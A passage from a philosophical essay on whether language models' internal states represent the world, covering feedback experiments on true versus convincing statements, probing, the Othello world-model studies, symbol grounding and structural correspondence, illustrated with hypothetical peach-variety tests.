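| True and convincing | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| True but unconvincing | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| False but convincing | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| False and unconvincing | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Before feedback, the model accepted true statements 20 points more often than false ones on average, and convincing statements 20 points more often than unconvincing ones. Ratings by sound increased the gap between convincing and unconvincing statements to 50 points but left the gap between true and false at 20. With ratings by checking, the gap between true and false grew to 60 points and the other stayed at 20. An ordinary test would mostly miss this difference, because it contains mostly convincing truths and unconvincing falsehoods. The gap between those two groups, the top and bottom rows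 of the table, grew from 40 points to 70 with ratings by sound and 80 with ratings by checking, so both kinds of feedback would seem to have worked.

Wen and colleagues' results resembled the column for ratings by sound, except when the researchers rewarded actual correctness. The proposed test would add a direct comparison on the same new statements between feedback based on the facts and feedback based on how statements sounded.

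The experiment would need two further controls. More training of any kind might change a model's answers, so a third copy should get the same ratings, randomly reassigned to the wrong statements. The researchers should also separate the topics the checkers could investigate from those they couldn't. If checkers could cut peaches open but couldn't find out how long a variety keeps in storage, Reynolds's account predicts better answers about flesh than about storage. Equal gains on both would suggest that the model had learned something more general from the feedback, such as caution about anything that sounds like advertising.

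If only the copy trained by checking became more sensitive to the truth, this would support Coelho Mollo and Millière's premise that fine-tuning can select states because they carry information about the world. It would be evidence that facts about peaches, and not just the amount of training or the sound of the sentences, explained the change in what the model said. If the base model already separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, feedback could improve it only slightly.

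The checkers' own mistakes provide the hardest cases. Suppose they misidentified one tree and rejected every true statement about its variety. If the model then rejects new true statements about that variety, its answers match the checkers' judgments. If it accepts them, its answers match the truth despite the feedback, perhaps because it is relying on other things it has read.

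## What can we learn by looking inside?

When a model's answers match the truth even where its checkers were wrong, we can't tell from the answers alone what it relied on. Researchers can examine a network more closely than Pepperberg could examine a parrot, because they can record and change the activity of every unit. But the recordings are long lists of numbers, so we need a standard for deciding when a pattern of activity represents something.

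Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives one. Suppose a language model has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This can be true only if some internal state represents parts of speech and was wrong about "waltzes". Harding therefore sets three conditions for a state to represent a property:

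1. The state carries information about the property.
2. The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. The state can misrepresent the property.

Many philosophers add that this use must help explain why the system succeeds. *Representation in large language models* (2025) doesn't require the third condition, and points out that a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success, as in Papineau's example of monkeys that raise false alarms about eagles. But the third condition requires only that a state can be wrong, not that every error does harm.

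Harding doesn't try to solve the grounding problem. Harding's conditions apply to whatever task a researcher chooses, and none of them concerns history, so anyone who accepts the historical criterion would need further evidence.

### What a probe can show

Suppose we want to know whether a language model has a state that tracks freestone peaches. We give it sentences that name hundreds of varieties and record the activity of one layer each time. We label each recording "freestone" or "clingstone" from growers' records. Then we train a probe on most of the recordings to predict their labels, and test it on varieties we left out. The model's own weights stay the same.

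If the probe succeeds, the layer carries information about the label, and we can estimate how much. When the two labels are equally common, our uncertainty about a variety's label is 1 bit before we use the probe. The probe's penalty for each variety is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave the right label. If the average penalty is 0.2 bits, the layer carries at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits of information about the label, and a better probe might extract more.

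This doesn't show that the model worked anything out, because the text may give the answer away. If clingstone varieties often had "Cling" in their names, a probe could succeed by detecting those letters. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is what a simple description of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. The probe's share of the gap is

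(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a ceiling of 1, a score of 0.9 covers 75 per cent of the gap if the floor is 0.6, but only about 17 per cent if the floor is 0.88.

In well-known work, researchers trained probes to read the coordinates of places from the activity of Llama-2, a language model. Garg found that a predictor using only short runs of letters in the places' names scored 0.61 for places around the world. The probes closed well over half of the gap between that and a perfect score, but for places in New York City they did no better than the letters.

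Other researchers had trained probes to detect whether a statement is true. For comparisons between numbers, the wording alone predicted the answer at least 97 per cent of the time, so a probe's success on them shows little. But probes trained on those comparisons also correctly classified 97 per cent of statements about Spanish–English translations, where a classifier that used only the wording did no better than chance. This is much better evidence of an internal state that tracks truth, because the two sets of statements share so little wording.

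A complicated probe might also compute the answer itself from information that the model never combined. And the model might not use the information a probe detects, as with a ripeness unit that no longer affects the word on the screen.

### Changing a state to see what follows

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state while the model is working and seeing whether its output changes. In one of Harding's examples, a model fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If it does so because some state represents "man" as singular, removing that information from the state should leave the model with roughly no preference.

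It is difficult to test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it from the model's internal activity. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so researchers have to remove it thoroughly enough that no plausible probe can recover it. The same activity also carries other information, and damage to that could change the answer too. Replacing the information with something false is more informative. If the model then behaves as though the false information were true, general damage is an unlikely explanation.

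### The board inside an Othello network

Researchers looked inside a small network trained on the game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. So knowing who placed a disc isn't enough to tell you its current colour.

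Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network with about 25 million weights on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network learned only to predict the next one. It never received the rules, a picture of the board or a reward for winning. On new games, its first choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memory can't explain this, because another network, trained without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, still chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

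They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the units' activity, got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong. Probes that were themselves small networks got only 1.7 per cent wrong in the best layer, compared with at least 25 per cent on an untrained network.

The intervention had three steps:

1. The network processed the first part of a game, and a probe read the board from its activity.
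2. The researchers chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activity little by little until the probe read the disc as black. They repeated this in each later layer.
3. The network completed its prediction, and they compared its top choices with the legal moves on the altered board.

If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's top eight choices and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The intervention reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. It worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, which is evidence against the view that the network's state only summarises the list of past moves.

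*Agentic Large Language Models* notes the worry that the more complicated probe had computed the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely answered it in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that a linear probe could read up to 99.6 per cent of the squares correctly if it classified discs as "mine" or "yours", from the current player's point of view, instead of black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, which explains why a linear rule for "black" had failed. They could also change the network's representation of the board just by adding a vector to its activity.

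| Change to the internal board | Average errors without it | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards a legal game could reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards no legal game could reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Garg later checked whether the probes could have succeeded using only information about who had placed each disc. A classifier given this information, but not the changes of colour, got about 80 per cent of the squares right. The original linear probe did worse. The "mine" and "yours" probe closed 92 per cent of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect score, so the network must keep track of the colour changes.

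The network's state therefore carries information about the board that its predictions depend on. The state can also be wrong by a standard that comes from training. After an intervention changes the state, the network predicts moves that are illegal on the real board, and training would have penalised those predictions. The network was trained only to predict the next token, so a state can meet Harding's conditions without any ratings or rewards.

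### What remains disputed

Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the Othello network in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) with a story about a crow that sits outside a window, where it can hear an Othello game but can't see the board. After many games, the crow starts calling out moves, nearly all of them legal. You then find that it has arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the discs on the board. You would naturally conclude that it was tracking the game and basing its calls on the seeds. Li and colleagues' intervention is like swapping one of the seeds and hearing the crow's next call change.

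The story supports the claim that the network does more than repeat common sequences of moves. It helps less in deciding what the network's states are about, because we already think crows perceive and remember things. The network would have learned the same states from a grid of lamps that switched between red and green under the same rules. If its states are about discs rather than lamps, the reason must be where its training data came from.

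The internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. A growing share of the empty squares are legal moves by then, so the network may have simpler rules for late positions. Yet when they altered the internal board late in a game, the predictions still changed to match, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

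Learning to predict moves doesn't guarantee a good internal board, either. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a test by Vafa and colleagues of a network trained on championship games instead of random ones. The network predicted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Li and colleagues also found the board harder to read from their championship network, and their best probe got 9.4 per cent of the squares wrong. Championship players choose from a much narrower range of positions, and the network had far fewer of their games to learn from, so it may have been able to rely more on common sequences.

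We would also like to know why training produced an internal board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports an experiment with a "myopic" Othello network, whose training discouraged it from preparing information for later predictions. Researchers could recover much less of the board from this network with probes. This suggests that the board forms partly because it helps the network predict later moves, which would support a claim about its selected function. But the myopic network was also worse at predicting moves, so it may have learned less overall.

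### From surroundings to words

The Othello network has no words for anything outside the game. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how a network comes to link a word with its surroundings. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, with notes about what was happening. Each word had one token for the notes and another for speech, so "book" in a note and "book" in speech were at first as different to the network as "book" and "train". The network had to learn any connection between the two "book" tokens.

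Wu and colleagues trained networks from random weights by next-token prediction, then tested 100 nouns in sentences that were not in the training data. For example, a note mentions that a child asked for a new book, and the child says "I love this". They compared the network's surprisal if the next spoken word is "book" with its surprisal at the same word when the note mentions a toy instead. Surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the word, and it is also the penalty in next-token prediction. If p is 0.2 after the matching note and 0.05 after the other one, surprisal is about 1.4 lower after the matching note.

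This difference grew during training in transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots, but hardly at all in an older design that compresses everything it has read into one running summary. At first, the difference was largest for words that often appeared in both notes and speech. Later, it kept growing while this pattern weakened, so the networks had learned more than which tokens occur together.

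Wu and colleagues looked for the link in attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. In the middle layers, some heads carried information from "book" in the note to the place where the network predicted the next spoken word. After 20,000 training steps, switching off these heads raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, which means that the right word's typical probability fell to about 43 per cent of what it had been. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left the average surprisal almost unchanged, at 4.76.

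This is good evidence that prediction alone can create an internal link and that the network uses it. But the link connects one piece of text to another. Wu and colleagues say this experiment can be seen as a study of symbol binding, or how symbols become connected with each other. Coelho Mollo and Millière would count this as relational grounding, not referential grounding.

A second experiment used photographs instead of notes. A network trained only on images turned each photograph into vectors, and the researchers made mismatched versions by using an image generator to replace the relevant object. The results were similar but somewhat weaker. A real book helped to cause the photograph, so the link here is a better candidate for referential grounding. But the experiment doesn't settle whether the state is about the book or only about a pattern in the picture.

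### When structure matches the world

The internal states of a model trained only on text may still be arranged like things in the world. Abdou and colleagues found such a match with colours. But matches are easy to find. If ten internal states have different levels of activity and ten peach varieties ripen on different dates, we can always pair them so that a more active state goes with a later peach. We could also pair the same states with ten cities in order of size. For this reason, Iwan Williams requires in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a match also explain the system's success.

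Williams's main example of a match that a system exploits in this way comes from the place cells in a rat's brain. Each place cell is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite each other, so their connections form something like a map. According to several models of route planning, the brain can run through this map while the rat stays still and find the shortest way to a goal. If these models are right, the rat gets there because the connections match the layout of its surroundings, and a wrong connection could send it the wrong way.

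A language model's internal states might match the world by coincidence, or only because they match something else. Its states for peach varieties might follow the order in which the varieties ripen only because they follow how often each name appears near "June", "July" or "August". That pattern in text could then explain the model's success at predicting text without reference to peaches themselves. For Williams, whether a text-only model represents the world therefore depends on which match explains its success, and on the task it succeeds at.

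Researchers could test part of this by moving the model's state for the Elberta peach towards its states for later-ripening varieties, then asking it when to pick Elbertas and which other peaches ripen at the same time. If all the answers changed consistently, the model would be using the order of its states. To decide whether that order is about ripening or only about text, we would also need to know what counted as success in training.

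*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that networks trained separately on text, images or recordings of brain activity arrange things in similar ways. Schnaus and colleagues tried to pair ten categories of images with their names, using only how the categories relate to each other in a vision model and how the names relate to each other in a language model. Of the 3,628,800 possible pairings, the one that fitted best was sometimes correct for all ten. A version of the method that could handle larger problems correctly classified 51 per cent of the images in a standard test, where guessing would get 10 per cent.

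These results weaken the objection that relations between words could fit indefinitely many sets of things equally well. In practice, the relations may be distinctive enough to pick out one pairing of words with things. Someone who knew the world but no Chinese might get further with Harnad's dictionary than Harnad expected. But the researchers' program, not the language model, made the pairing. A model trained only on text has no images to compare with its words. Its predictions would be the same if nobody ever made the comparison, so by Williams's standard it doesn't exploit the match.

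The similarities are also uneven. In one study that Ramidi and Scharp cite, the average correlation between a language model's word relations and those in recordings of brain activity was only about 0.09. Ramidi and Scharp reject some researchers' suggestion that models share a structure because they are discovering a fundamental level of reality. They consider whether the structure comes from the training algorithms, the human brain or conditions on Earth. Conditions on Earth would be a good source for a word like "peach", which refers to something found on Earth.

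### Following one state through feedback

The Othello networks and Wu and colleagues' networks learned by prediction. To find out what feedback adds, researchers could follow one internal state through fine-tuning and separately measure how well it tracks something and how much it affects the model's answers.

Suppose researchers use a probe to find a state in a base model that tracks whether a peach variety is freestone. When they strengthen the state by a fixed amount, the probability that the model calls a variety "freestone" rises by 10 percentage points. They then fine-tune two copies of the model with ratings from people who check every answer in an orchard. They ask the first copy about varieties for which the state is right 90 per cent of the time, and the second about varieties for which it is right only half the time. At regular intervals, they test the probe again and strengthen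 the state by the same amount as before.

Comparing the two copies is like comparing the blush unit with the leaf unit, but in a real language model. If the state's effect rises to 30 points in the first copy and stays at 10 in the second, feedback has strengthened the state's influence because of what the state tracks. If the probe's accuracy stays the same in both copies, feedback has changed how the model uses the information without changing how much it has. If the effect rises equally in both, the training may simply have increased the model's confidence in the answer "freestone".

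To tell whether a state is about peaches or about the raters' beliefs, the researchers would need to train more copies of the system with raters who make a known mistake. If a state that tracks the mistake gains influence while the one that tracks the fruit loses it, feedback has favoured the state about the raters' beliefs.

Existing studies provide parts of the method. Wu and colleagues tested the same kinds of attention heads at several points in training. Switching off the aggregate heads had no effect at 500 steps but a large effect at 20,000. But their training had no feedback stage. Laubrock compared models before and after fine-tuning, but the model he fine-tuned himself learned from labelled examples, not from ratings of its own answers.

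Even a clear result from the full test would have two interpretations. Someone who thinks a state's content depends on the function it was selected for could say that reward gave this state the function of tracking freestone peaches. Someone who thinks the state already represented the peaches before feedback could accept the same measurements and say that reward only increased that representation's influence on the model's output.
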